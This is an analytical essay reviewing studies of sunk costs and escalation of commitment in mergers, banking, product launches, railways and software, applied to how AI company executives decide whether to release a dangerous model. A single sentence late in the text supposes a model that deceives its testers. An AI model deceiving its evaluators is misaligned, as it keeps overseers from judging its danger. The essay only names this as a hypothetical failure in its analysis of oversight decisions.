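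The completion effect is a greater willingness to continue a project because it is nearly finished, whatever it has cost. It can be rational, since little work remains and only a complete project delivers the benefit. People may also want the satisfaction of finishing, which might lead them to continue even when the last step costs more than the result is worth. Either way, the money already spent isn't the cause, so two projects equally close to the end should be equally hard to stop even if one has cost ten times as much.

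Being close to finishing a project may also affect what people say about it. *The Consequences of Completion* reports three studies, one of groups and two of individuals, that linked being near completion to decision-makers' willingness to conceal negative information. For an AI company, concealment could be more serious than a reluctance to stop, because a board can weigh a danger only if someone reports it.

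### Smaller effects and failures to find one

The sunk cost effect has also been hard to find in experiments where people make real decisions instead of imagined ones. In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues, 2007), players of a computer game dug for treasure on islands. They paid either a high or a low cost to reach each island, then decided when to move on. Players could not infer from this cost how much treasure was left, so it should not have affected how long they stayed. The researchers varied eleven features of the game that might strengthen the effect, such as how the screen displayed costs and whether players could see an island's value on arrival. The effect was surprisingly small, and few of the changes made much difference to it.

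More recent experiments have had conflicting results. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) had people make an initial investment and then decide whether to continue with another one. They found no standard sunk cost bias. Martens and Orzen (2021) found sunk cost effects in a laboratory, and thought a mixture of prospect theory and people's wish to justify themselves best explained these effects.

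Part of the disagreement may come from whether people had a chance to learn. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* lists the treasure game among several experiments in which the effect shrank or vanished when people could learn from repeated decisions. A player who stays too long on one island soon sees the result and can do better on the next, while someone who answers a single question about a plane gets no such chance. AI companies fall somewhere between the two, because they release models often enough to learn what customers will pay for but get little feedback about a rare disaster until it happens.

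Studies conflict on whether expertise also helps. In a 1990 study by Garland and other colleagues, people who knew the field they were deciding about showed no sunk cost effect. Accountants and business students have also made better decisions than psychology students about whether to continue a property project. But bank employees trained in economic decisions still favoured a holiday they had already paid for.

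Roth and colleagues combined 98 estimates from research between 1976 and 2013 in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They found clear evidence of a sunk cost effect overall. The effect was especially strong among students and young people, who were the participants in much of this research, and familiarity with economic decisions did not reliably reduce it. If the directors of AI companies resemble the older adults in these studies more than the undergraduates, the average overstates how strongly they would react.

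Most usefully, Roth and colleagues divided the studies by the kind of decision people faced. In a progress decision, such as the one about the radar-evading plane, someone has started a project that will yield nothing without more money and must choose whether to put more in. In a utilisation decision, such as the one about the theatre ticket, someone has already paid in full for something and must choose whether, or how much, to use it. Roth and colleagues thought earlier researchers had been wrong to treat the two as interchangeable, because both the size of the sunk-cost effect and the factors that change it depend on the type of decision.

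A meta-analysis also has the weaknesses of the studies it includes. Where spending and completion rose together in progress studies, the average will include some of the completion effect. Questionnaires like the ski-trip one may have let people treat price as a sign of quality, which would inflate the average for utilisation decisions. So the 98 estimates make it very unlikely that the effect is imaginary, but they are a poor guide to how large it would be in a test that avoided these problems.

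The largest field experiment they describe found no sunk cost effect. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices and measured how much they used. Paying more did not lead households to use more. The product was cheap and useful, which may have left little room for a sunk cost effect, but the same is true of a $15 season ticket.

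### What firms do with businesses they have bought

Students and shoppers risk little in these experiments. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) examines whether chief executives were slower to sell a company they had bought if it had cost more.

Comparing expensive and cheap acquisitions would not show whether the price itself makes firms keep a business longer. A chief executive may pay more for a business because it is better, or because they believe it is, and keep it longer for that reason. The study therefore needed a change in price that came after the decision to buy and was unrelated to the quality of the business.

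In some mergers, the price can change after the buyer has committed to the deal. The buyer pays in its own shares, and the contract fixes the number of shares instead of their dollar value. The deal then takes about 105 days on average to complete. Suppose a buyer agrees to hand over 10 million shares when they trade at $50, for a price of $500 million. If a rise in the stock market lifts the buyer's shares to $55 before completion, the price becomes $550 million, even though the buyer was already bound by the contract and has learned nothing new about the company it is buying.

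A company's own share price can rise for reasons that also affect whether it later sells a business, such as good management. Guenzel therefore used only the part of the change that came from the market as a whole, adjusted for how strongly the buyer's industry usually moves with the market, and subtracted the rise that investors would normally expect. The change in cost, as a share of the buyer's own value, is:

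ΔC = ΔR × (share of the price paid in stock) × (deal value ÷ buyer's market value)

ΔR is the unexpected market movement between signing and completion. For example, suppose a buyer is paying entirely in stock for a business worth 15% of the buyer's value. If the market moves the buyer's shares by 8.5%, the cost changes by about 1.3% of the buyer's value.

The sample consisted of 279 American acquisitions that the buyers later sold off completely and a matched set that they did not. The median deal was worth $99 million. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these accidental cost changes, a difference of about 1.3% of the buyer's value, lowered the rate at which buyers later sold the business by 8 to 9%. For example, if 10 in 100 such businesses would otherwise have been sold in a given year, about 9 would be. By comparison, a slump in the acquired business's industry raised the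 rate by nearly half.

Guenzel used the same method to estimate how long executives delayed selling acquisitions that had become more expensive by accident. He estimated when each buyer would have announced the sale if the price had not changed. The median delay was 38 days and the average was 87. The buyers' shares did 3.9% worse than their industry over that period, mostly in cases where the acquired business was a large part of the firm. He treats this as only suggestive, since a company that is already doing badly may be more likely to sell.

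Several checks support the idea that the higher price itself made companies keep their acquisitions. If a rising market had this effect for some other reason, market movements just after completion should have had it too, but they had none. Movements before completion also had no effect in deals that fixed the price in dollars, where a rising market left the cost unchanged. Sale prices did not cluster around the original price, as they might have if buyers had refused to sell until someone offered what they had paid. A more expensive deal could still change the buyer in some way the data don't show, but it doesn't drain the buyer's cash, because the buyer hands over the same number of shares whatever they are worth.

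The effect was also larger while the chief executive who had made the deal was still in charge. The same increase in cost reduced sales by 13% under that executive and by 7% under a successor, and the second figure was barely distinguishable from zero. This difference fits Staw's experiments on people responsible for an earlier decision.

The effect also varied with a firm's access to funds and its size. It was about 13% in firms that could easily raise funds and 6% in firms that could not, presumably because a firm short of cash has to sell regardless of how its executives feel. Among the chief executives who had made the deals, it was about 16% in the smallest quarter of firms and 8% in the largest. Guenzel takes size as a rough sign of how sophisticated the chief executive is. A leading AI company is large and has plenty of money while investors are willing, so its access to funds suggests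 a larger effect and its size suggests a smaller one.

This is the best evidence that sunk costs influence experienced people with a lot at stake, but the effect was limited. The executives did not keep bad businesses indefinitely, and their decisions to sell depended mostly on factors unrelated to chance differences in the price they had paid.

### Basketball players

Professional basketball offered an earlier test outside the laboratory. Teams in America's National Basketball Association take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, and a team that uses a valuable early pick on a disappointing player cannot get it back. Once the season starts, coaches can see how well each player performs, so his draft position should no longer affect how much he plays. Staw and Hoang reported in 1995 that players chosen early got more time on court and had longer careers than their performance seemed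 to justify.

Teams choose players early because they think they are good. A coach might reasonably stick with an early choice after a poor first season, since one season's statistics are noisy and the team's scouts saw something in him. Camerer and Weber re-examined the question in 1999 with more attention to such rational explanations, and found a smaller effect. Some of the apparent response to sunk cost was probably a reasonable belief about talent, or at least an honest one that changed slowly. Even the smaller effect is open to doubt because, as Guenzel points out, it is hard to rule out that teams were too optimistic at first and corrected their beliefs gradually.

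The same doubt applies to AI. A company that spends heavily on a model usually does so because small-scale experiments were promising, so it starts with high expectations. If executives then play down a worrying test result, they may be relying on those expectations rather than reacting to the amount spent. The accidental price changes in mergers avoid this problem. A comparable accident in AI would be a sudden rise in the cost of rented chips halfway through a training run, which would make the model more expensive but no better.

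### From these studies to a finished model

Most of this evidence is about whether to spend more on something unfinished, which is the choice a company faces when it finds a danger partway through a training run. If the run is 90% complete, the company has spent most of the money and is also close to having a usable model. The experiments by Conlon and Garland suggest that being close to completion will affect the decision more than the money spent. A cheap run would then be almost as hard to stop near the end as an expensive one. Similarly, the pressure to pay for another round of retraining would depend on how close the engineers believe they are to a repair.

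General release is different because the company has already paid for the model and is choosing whether to use it. The completion effect should disappear at that point, but it could survive if the people involved consider the project complete at launch rather than at the end of training. A team that has written the announcement and prepared the servers might feel nearly finished. That would be a reason to expect more pressure late in launch preparations, again regardless of what the training cost.

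The theatre experiment is the closest to a release decision, because people had already paid in full and could choose whether to use their tickets. But it is weak evidence, since the effect was modest and appeared in only half the season, and the much larger experiment in Zambia found nothing similar. Ho, Png and Reza (2017) provide some support, finding that sunk costs affected how much people in Singapore drove their cars. All these people were deciding about their own consumption, and most had little to lose. A company deciding on release has tests, lawyers and customers to consider, and could do great harm to others. Nobody knows whether higher stakes would make its executives reason more carefully or make them more reluctant to accept the loss.

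Timing may matter more than these differences. In the theatre study, the effect had disappeared after six months, and Roth and colleagues found across many studies that it weakens with time when people decide whether to use something they have already paid for. People seem to write off a payment gradually. Companies usually decide about release soon after training ends, when the spending is recent. If the effect also fades for companies, delaying release by several months for more tests would reduce the influence of the money already spent.

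Withholding a model is also a milder step than the ones people resisted in most of these studies. An executive who sells a business or abandons a half-built plane has to accept the loss for good. Roth and colleagues describe Thaler's idea that people keep a mental account for each purchase and hate to close it at a loss. A company that withholds a model can leave the account open, because it still has the model. A sunk cost effect should therefore make executives reluctant to scrap an expensive model, but it might as easily lead them to pay for more repairs as to release it.

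The merger data give a rough sense of scale, on the bold assumption that releasing a model works like keeping a business. Guenzel measured costs relative to the value of the firm, reasoning that a $10 million loss feels larger to a small company than to a big one. For an AI company worth $500 billion, a final training run that cost $500 million is 0.1% of its value. By his estimate, an extra cost of that size would reduce the rate of giving up by less than 1%. If executives think of the $5 billion they have spent on the whole research programme, the figure is about 6%. The λS in the formula for a biased company is based on the assumption that people respond to the number of dollars, not their share of the firm's value. If that is right, the effect would be greater. Guenzel chose the proportional measure because it seemed more natural, so his results don't show which measure is right.

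## Why people defend projects they approved

In Guenzel's merger data, an accidental rise in price had less effect after a new chief executive replaced the one who made the deal. This suggests that people feel pressure to defend a decision because they made it, and that they could feel this pressure even if the project had been cheap.

An executive who approved a training run may want to believe that the decision was right, or to convince the people who decide their pay and promotion that it was. Or they may still think well of the model, since they would not have approved the run otherwise. Any of the three could lead to the same release, but they affect different people and call for different evidence.

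### Staw's two divisions

The psychologist Barry Staw ran the best-known experiment on this subject, *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), with 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. They imagined handling the finances of a declining company, which had $10 million to develop either its consumer or its industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that another financial officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which either the funded division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, or the reverse. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked.

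Students gave the most to the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had turned out badly. Staw explained this as self-justification. People who have caused a bad result want to keep seeing themselves as competent, so they put more into the failing choice, hoping it will recover and prove them right.

Two recent attempts to repeat the experiment give the idea less support. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, used nearly the same materials with 400 people recruited online. On average, they gave the following amounts, out of $20 million, to the division that had received the first investment:

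| Results since the first investment | Participant chose the division | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People who had made the first choice gave it more money than people who had not, as Staw found. But the difference was $2.5 million after good results and $1.4 million after bad ones. Self-justification would produce a larger difference after bad results, because people have no need to defend a choice that turned out well. Both groups also gave a failing division less than half of the new money.

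Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever division was doing better. Unlike Staw's students, these participants did not briefly explain their first choice in writing, so the choice may have felt less like their own. Earlier attempts to replicate the effect had mixed results. One found it in simulated management decisions, another did not find it in marketing, and a third found it among German but not Chinese participants. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the results of another attempt, from 2022, as mixed.

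Staw's design also has a weakness that better replications would not remove. People who choose the consumer division usually think it is the better investment, while people told that a colleague chose it may disagree. Those who chose it might later give it more money because they still believe in it, not because they need to defend themselves. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) tested this in two experiments. People who had not made the first decision but agreed with it reinvested about as much as people who had made it, and responsibility had no further effect once the researchers accounted for these preferences.

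Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, got a different result when they used real money. Their participants played a card game based on poker, in which each bet cost more than the last. Players made every bet in half of the rounds, and the computer made the early bets in the other half. With the same cards, players were more likely to keep betting if they had made the earlier bets themselves. This remained true in two further experiments after allowing for whether players liked the initial bet. Players made worse decisions overall when they were responsible for the earlier bets, but when they weren't, they were more prone to abandon hands that were worth playing. A reviewer with no stake in an AI model might likewise be too quick to shelve it.

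Responsibility therefore probably does make people persist, though less reliably than the fame of Staw's experiment suggests.

### When persisting is good for the manager

Self-justification involves some self-deception, but economists have proposed an explanation in which the manager knows the project is bad. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut argued in 1989 that continuing can still be the manager's best choice, because stopping would reveal an earlier mistake and harm the manager's career. Boot (1992), in *Why Hang on to Losers?*, applied similar reasoning to companies that own failing businesses, and showed that managers who care about their reputations will sell too few of those businesses.

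To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers pick a good project 80% of the time and unskilled managers 40% of the time, but employers can't observe skill directly. Once a project is under way, its manager learns privately whether it is good. Good projects always succeed, while bad ones succeed by luck one time in five. Continuing a bad project costs the firm $10 million on average.

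Suppose there are 100 skilled and 100 unskilled managers. The skilled managers start 20 bad projects and the unskilled managers start 60. A manager who stops a project reveals that it was bad, so employers will put the chance that this manager is skilled at 20 in 80, or 25%.

Suppose instead that every manager with a bad project carries on. The skilled managers will then have 84 successes (80 good projects and 4 lucky ones) and the unskilled managers 52. Employers will put the chance that a manager is skilled at 84 in 136, or about 62%, after a success and at 25% after a failure, the same as if the manager had stopped. A manager with a bad project therefore has a one in five chance of being rated at 62% and is otherwise rated at 25%, for an average of about 32%.

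Continuing raises the manager's expected reputation by about 7 percentage points. If each point is worth $50,000 in future pay, the gain is roughly $370,000. Continuing also loses the firm $10 million. Even if the manager's bonus shrinks by 1% of that loss, or $100,000, the manager still gains roughly $270,000.

This argument works only if the manager knows something that employers don't. If employers had seen the same bad news, they would already have lowered their estimate to 25%, and a lucky success would not change their minds. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which this difference in knowledge was a key factor in when people escalated. The manager must also have some chance of hiding the mistake, or at least of delaying its discovery. Cho and Cohen (1997) studied large sales of businesses by American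 corporations between 1983 and 1987, and their evidence suggests that managers keep a poor performer for as long as they can "blur" its results. Boot points to the threat of a takeover as a further limit on this delay. If managers refuse to sell failing businesses, an outsider can profit by taking over the whole firm and selling them, although that threat is credible only for some firms.

Observers seem to penalise people for stopping. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) described a chief executive in a position much like that of the aircraft company in Arkes and Blumer's question. Readers rated the executive as more honest and well-meaning for finishing the inferior product. In a second experiment with real money, people entrusted 29% more to a partner who had made the same choice. Umphres (2020) found that people who persisted also seemed more competent, but only if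 they had already invested in the project. Without an earlier investment, people who declined to spend money were rated higher.

It is less clear that people persist to win this approval. In a third experiment, Dorison and colleagues told some participants that another player would see their choice and could reward them for it, and told others that nobody would see it. Both groups were equally likely to persist. The researchers suggest that people may have absorbed other people's expectations so thoroughly that being observed makes no difference. It is also possible that reputation didn't motivate them. However, participants in the online experiment had only small sums at stake, and executives have a much stronger reason to think about appearances because their careers can depend on them.

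Visible failure can hurt people's careers in some professions. In *Credit and Punishment*, Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017) followed nearly 1,500 corporate bankers and found that they were more likely to leave their bank after one of their borrowers defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit rating cut. This gives bankers a reason to delay bad news, but also a reason to keep a small loss from growing into a visible default.

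### Bad loans and new managers

Banks offer a test of these ideas outside the laboratory, because a manager who made a loan can often choose when to admit that the borrower is struggling. The bank can keep treating the loan as sound, make a provision (set money aside in case the borrower doesn't repay), or write the loan off as lost.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, banks were more willing to recognise bad loans, both through provisions and through write-offs. The researchers had predicted this because new managers would have no earlier decision to defend. Provisions and write-offs did not predict which managers would leave, so the pattern cannot be explained simply by banks dismissing people after announcing losses.

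This fits both self-justification and career concerns, and the data can't separate them. The new managers' own incentives could also explain it. If they recognise as many losses as possible straight away, the previous managers get the blame and later results look better. In that case, some of the write-offs may be excessive, and the old managers may have judged the loans correctly.

Banks in trouble may also change their managers before any losses appear in the accounts. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids that problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left only because they had reached retirement age. The new chief executives still raised provisions and also reduced lending. The increase in provisions did not come from "evergreening", in which a bank makes new loans to a failing borrower so that the old ones appear sound. Share prices fell after the changes.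 This is good evidence that a new chief executive makes a bank more cautious, but it does not establish that the previous ones were hiding their mistakes.

### Launching a product after bad news

In the experiments closest to a release decision, managers decide what to do about a new product whose prospects have got worse. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave this decision to senior executives. Depending on the version, between 45% and 100% of them kept a product on the market when the figures favoured dropping it. All 20 academic experts given the same financial information dropped it. Giving executives better information did not greatly reduce their bias towards keeping the product, so a lack of facts was not its main cause.

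Many companies try to prevent this by reviewing projects during development so that managers can cancel weak ones. In the doctoral dissertation *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, Schmidt observes that projects with ominous forecasts often pass these reviews and then fail in the market, at a much higher cost. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone suggested that managers would be especially reluctant to stop innovative products, perhaps because of the excitement around them. Their results supported the idea that such projects attract unusually strong commitment. Leading AI models are closer to innovative products than to modest improvements on old ones.

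None of this explains why managers persist. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, designed an experiment to separate three possible reasons:

- Managers who made the first decision may understand the bad news but refuse to change course, for instance because they fear losing face.
- Having made the first decision may lead them to misread the news.
- Anyone who started with a high opinion of the product may misread the news, whether or not they made the decision.

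The 142 participants, who were business students and mid-level managers, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for controlling truck emissions. An analyst reported that the valve's success depended on its market share (weighted 70%), the main competitor's response (22%) and market growth (8%). The report was favourable, and in some versions very favourable.

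Some participants then decided whether to launch the valve. They read that a success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who launched it became its brand manager. The others only gave anonymous opinions to a boss who would make the decision. In the scenario, this second group then spent two years on a different project before the company asked them to help review the valve.

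By that time, a production problem that nobody could fix had kept the valve's market share well below the forecast. The market had grown faster than expected, and there was no news about the competitor. In the analyst's new report, the expected value of continuing was well below the cash the company was certain to get by selling the machinery. Participants could continue with the product or withdraw it. The researchers left out 12 people who had decided against the launch or whose early forecasts were too pessimistic to support it. Of the other 130 participants, 68 (52%) chose to continue.

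To find out where they went wrong, the researchers asked participants to rate each factor, to say how much each one mattered, and to give an overall forecast, both before and after the bad news. A consistent forecast should follow from the ratings and weights:

overall judgement = (weight of share × rating of share) + (weight of competitor × rating of competitor) + (weight of growth × rating of growth)

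Suppose a neutral reader of the second report rates market share at 3 out of 10, the competitor at 5 and growth at 8. With the analyst's weights, the overall score is 3.8. An optimist might rate the same market share at 4, and give growth a weight of 28% and market share only 50%. The score is then 5.3, just above the middle of the scale, although the optimist has accepted that sales were poor and made only small adjustments.

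Participants with a better first impression of the valve rated the same figures for market share and growth more highly. Participants also gave more weight to factors on which the news seemed good and less to those on which it seemed bad, although nothing in the report suggested that any factor had become more or less important. They then counted their first impression again when they made the overall forecast. Some influence from earlier beliefs is reasonable, since one set of results can be misleading, but it is a mistake to count the same belief several times.

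Participants who had launched the valve themselves were more likely to continue with it, but they did not misread the news any more than those who had only given an opinion. Once the researchers controlled for what people now believed about the valve, the effect of having launched it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that misplaced faith in the product, rather than personal involvement, drove escalation.

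The second half of that conclusion goes further than the data support. Having launched the valve multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before the researchers adjusted for beliefs and by about 2.2 afterwards, so the estimated effect hardly shrank but became less certain. With about 130 people, the experiment could not distinguish a large effect from none. The results do show that people can escalate without having made the first decision, which is a serious problem for any account based only on self-justification or career concerns.

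It is also unclear whether participants' beliefs came before their decisions. Participants gave their second set of ratings after deciding whether to continue, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match the decision. The researchers argue against this by pointing out that having launched the valve had no effect on the ratings. But that rules out only adjustments that came from having launched it. Someone who continued for another reason could still have changed their beliefs afterwards to fit the decision.

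People can misread information about a failing project without avoiding it. In three experiments on escalation, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias in how people searched for information after their first decision had turned out badly. If the same is true at AI companies, executives who believe in a model may be quite willing to order more safety tests, and the bias would appear only when they interpret the results.

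### Which causes matter most

Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles combined the results of more than 160 studies of escalation in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found strong evidence that people persist more after spending more money or time, though those studies have the problems discussed earlier. Personal responsibility also affected persistence. According to Doerflinger and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that preferring the original choice had a small effect, too weak to explain all of the effect of responsibility.

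That would put past spending first, responsibility second and preference third, but the order is uncertain. Responsibility should have a stronger effect when people really make the first decision than when they only imagine making it, but Sleesman and colleagues found no such difference. Few of the studies measured what people believed before the first decision. Great faith in a project could produce much of what researchers have attributed to spending and responsibility, if it leads people both to spend more and to feel responsible. Sleesman and colleagues also noted that researchers had neglected social and organisational causes, such as the wish to protect one's reputation, so career concerns could rank anywhere.

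### Who approves the run and who reads the tests

Releasing a model at an AI company involves at least three judgements: approving the training run, interpreting the safety tests, and approving the release. The chief executive may approve both the training run and the release, and may also appoint the testers.

Self-justification should affect mainly the person who approved the run. If it is strong, a chief executive who championed a $50 million model against colleagues' advice will find that model harder to withhold than a $5 billion model that a predecessor began. This prediction differs from that of the sunk cost effect, and a company that changed its leadership between training and release would provide a natural test. Career concerns could affect more people, including a head of research who assured the board that the model would be safe. These concerns, like the wish to save face in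 Doody's argument, should be strongest when only people inside the company know about a worrying result.

Faith in the model is harder to contain, because it can affect people who had no part in approving the run. Safety test results are often open to interpretation, and faith can influence how people read them. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help in one set of tests and refuses in another. A reviewer who expects the model to be safe might decide that the first set was unrealistic and that the second is closer to how customers will use the model. Each judgement could be sensible, and the reviewer might have no career at stake and feel no need to defend the project. Having someone other than the approver judge the results (see "Deciding before the money is spent") would help little if that person had spent a year hearing how good the model would be.

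Reviewers can have the opposite bias. A safety researcher who has long expected models to become dangerous might give too much weight to the alarming set of tests. The experiments on product launches included only people who began with favourable opinions, so they don't show how strong this bias would be.

These experiments differ from many decisions about AI in a more basic way. In Staw's company and in the valve case, the investment had performed poorly, so stopping meant admitting a mistake. But if a model is dangerous because it is very good at biology or at breaking into computers, the training run worked, and the executive who approved it can withhold the model and still claim to have been right.

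In the career model, stopping a project harms a manager's reputation because unskilled managers have more bad projects. Suppose instead that skilled teams produce a dangerously capable AI model 60% of the time and unskilled teams 20% of the time. If half of all teams are skilled, an observer who learns that a team withheld such a model should raise their estimate that the team is skilled from 50% to 75%. Withholding the model would then help the team members' careers, and self-justification would give them no reason to release it.

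Withholding a model because it is dangerous can still reveal a failure, for example if the model deceives its testers or if safeguards that engineers promised would be ready don't work. It can also reflect badly on an executive who told investors that the model would be on sale by a certain date. These people have an earlier judgement to defend, even though the prediction that the model would be powerful was correct. Outsiders may also doubt that danger is the real reason, because a company with a disappointing model could say the same thing. To get credit for holding a model back, the company would need to show convincing evidence of what the model can do.

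## Large projects: hard to stop, sometimes abandoned when finished

A new chief executive with no earlier decision to defend can still find a large project hard to stop. They may inherit hundreds of people hired to work on it, contracts with suppliers and delivery dates promised to customers.

### How an organisation becomes committed

Most research on escalation has studied individuals, often in laboratories. Ross and Staw's *Expo 86* (1986) studied a government. British Columbia had decided to host a world's fair in Vancouver, and in 1978 it expected to lose $6 million on it. By 1985 the projected loss had passed $300 million, but the province still went ahead.

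Ross and Staw saw signs of self-justification and of biased reading of the news, but they thought institutions mattered too. They proposed that escalation starts with the nature of the project and the psychology of the people in charge, and that the structure around the project can take over later. They revised this model several times up to 1993, as Rice (2010), in *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour*, a doctoral thesis on the history of the field, records. The fuller versions include four kinds of cause:

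- features of the project, such as a large payoff that arrives only at the end
- psychological causes, such as the wish to justify an earlier decision
- social causes, such as the fear of losing face in front of colleagues or voters
- organisational causes, such as departments, budgets and political alliances that depend on the project

An AI model could go through similar stages. At first a company continues a training run because early results are promising. Then its chief executive praises the model in public. By the time the model is finished, a sales team may have targets that depend on it, and other teams may have designed products around it. If tests then reveal a danger, all these people have reasons to argue for release. Few of them approved the training or know what it cost, so their pressure isn't a sunk cost effect. A cheap model that many products rely on could be harder to withhold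 than an expensive one that no product relies on yet.

Stopping can also be expensive. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, suggest that decisions to continue may depend on costs that an organisation will pay only if it stops, such as cancellation fees. Suppose a government would lose another $50 million by finishing a project and $80 million by cancelling it. It should finish, even though the project loses money. The $80 million is not a sunk cost, because the government can still avoid paying it. An observer who overlooked the cancellation fees would wrongly conclude that the government was wasting money by continuing.

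The evidence that escalation moves through stages is thin, since it comes from a few detailed cases. Rice also found that researchers had often failed to define basic terms such as "success", "failure" and "commitment", and judged the field to be in a poor state. The four kinds of cause are best treated as a list of things to look for, not as a measure of how strong each one is or a sequence that every project follows.

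### Commitments made before the formal decision

Organisations can become committed to a project before they have spent much money on it. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) examines two Dutch railways: the Betuweroute, a freight line from Rotterdam towards Germany, and HSL-South, a high-speed line towards Belgium. The paper defines lock-in as over-commitment, either to an inefficient project before the formal decision to build it or to inefficient plans for the project after that decision.

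Parliament formally decided to build both lines in 1996. Cantarelli and colleagues argue that the real decision came in 1992, when the government began a special planning procedure for each. By then it had already made agreements with neighbouring countries. For the Betuweroute, it had also settled on a new railway before anyone had properly studied alternatives such as carrying more freight by inland waterway. A later parliamentary inquiry concluded that the cabinet had chosen the planning procedure partly because it would make the decision harder to reverse.

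How badly the projects seem to have gone depends heavily on the choice of date. The estimates below are calculated from the final costs and overruns that Cantarelli and colleagues report.

| Railway | Estimate in 1992 | Estimate in 1996 | Final cost | Overrun since 1992 | Overrun since 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €2.8 billion | €4.1 billion | €4.7 billion | 65% | 13% |
| HSL-South | €1.4 billion | €3.4 billion | €7.2 billion | 404% | 110% |

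By this account, the expected cost of HSL-South more than doubled between the real decision and the formal one, and parliament approved the project anyway. By then the government had invested mostly time, and its agreements and public statements committed it more than the money it had already spent.

It is hard to be sure that 1992 was the point of no return. Cantarelli and colleagues identified it afterwards, in two projects they knew had gone ahead, and nearly every large railway involves early agreements and political supporters. To show that these cause lock-in, researchers would also need to examine cancelled projects that had the same agreements and supporters. The Dutch government did change some of its plans under pressure, for instance by adding a stop at Antwerp to the high-speed line.

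AI companies could also effectively commit to a release before formally approving it. By the time a board gives its approval after the safety tests, the company may already have announced a date, promised the model to large customers and retired the computers that ran its predecessor. *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects* (2019), a set of slides on failing IT projects, warns that organisations can escalate their commitment to a launch date as well as to a project. A team might insist on keeping to the date even if none of its members were especially attached to the model.

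### Low estimates and getting in deep

Large projects usually cost more than their planners predicted. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) compares final costs with the estimates made at the time of the investment decision, adjusted for inflation. On average, the 243 dams cost 96% more than estimated, the 264 rail projects 40% more, and the 100 power plants 36% more. The rail projects also delivered about a third less benefit than forecast.

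Flyvbjerg thinks optimism explains part of this, but that planners of big projects also often mislead people on purpose. A consultant told him about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that nothing would be built if they gave the true figures. Once work begins, planners can rely on other people's reluctance to stop. The film director Elia Kazan described doing this to the head of Columbia Pictures. Kazan would hire the actors, build the sets and start filming as quickly as possible, to "get the studio in deep" before anyone could see the real cost.

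Flyvbjerg thinks Kazan's trick works because the studio head falls for the sunk cost fallacy, but it could also work on someone who ignores sunk costs. Suppose a government expects a railway to cost €1 billion and bring benefits worth €1.5 billion. After it has spent the €1 billion, engineers report that they need another €0.8 billion. The full cost of €1.8 billion is more than the railway is worth, so the government should never have started. But it can now get benefits of €1.5 billion for €0.8 billion, so it should finish.

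Each decision to continue a project can be right even when the project as a whole was a mistake, so a cost overrun does not prove escalation of commitment. A finished AI model has almost no costs left to pay, so releasing it will nearly always look financially worthwhile, however foolish the original investment was.

### How often software projects escalate

Software projects are closer to AI projects than railways are. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, sent questionnaires to 2,231 American auditors who monitor companies' computer systems, and 579 replied. They asked how often troubled projects kept receiving money when the auditor thought the company should have stopped or redirected them. The 361 respondents with enough experience said, on average, that this happened in 38% of their last five projects, 30% of all the projects they had worked on, and 38% of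 software projects in general. The continued funding lasted 21 months on average.

Most respondents then described one project that had escalated. The others described a completed project that had gone smoothly enough that they never thought anyone should stop it.

| | Escalated projects | Smooth projects |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and successful | 23% | 84% |
| Abandoned before completion | 18% | 4% |
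| Average budget overrun, where there was one | 156% | 18% |
| Average delay, where there was one | 133% | 22% |

The gap between 23% and 84% is weak evidence that persistence caused failure. The auditors chose the second group because those projects had gone well, so it was almost certain to do better. A fairer comparison would be between troubled projects that companies continued and equally troubled ones that they stopped. The auditors also already knew how the projects had turned out when they judged them. Even so, nearly a quarter of the projects they would have stopped or redirected succeeded.

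In the survey, Keil and colleagues also asked whether the main decision-maker had used certain arguments for continuing. Arguments about being close to the end separated escalated projects from smooth ones better than arguments about past spending, self-justification or managers' private interests, and correctly classified over 70% of the projects in each group. This agrees with Conlon and Garland's experiments. In practice, though, people do not separate past spending from nearness to completion. Auditors' answers about the phrase "too much invested to quit" matched their answers about completion so closely that Keil and colleagues dropped the phrase as a measure of sunk costs.

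A project can seem closer to completion than it is. Programmers' estimates of their progress often rise steadily to 90% and then barely move, and some projects have stayed at "90% complete" for half their duration. Similarly, engineers trying to retrain a dangerous model may fix most of the known failures quickly and then struggle for months with the rest.

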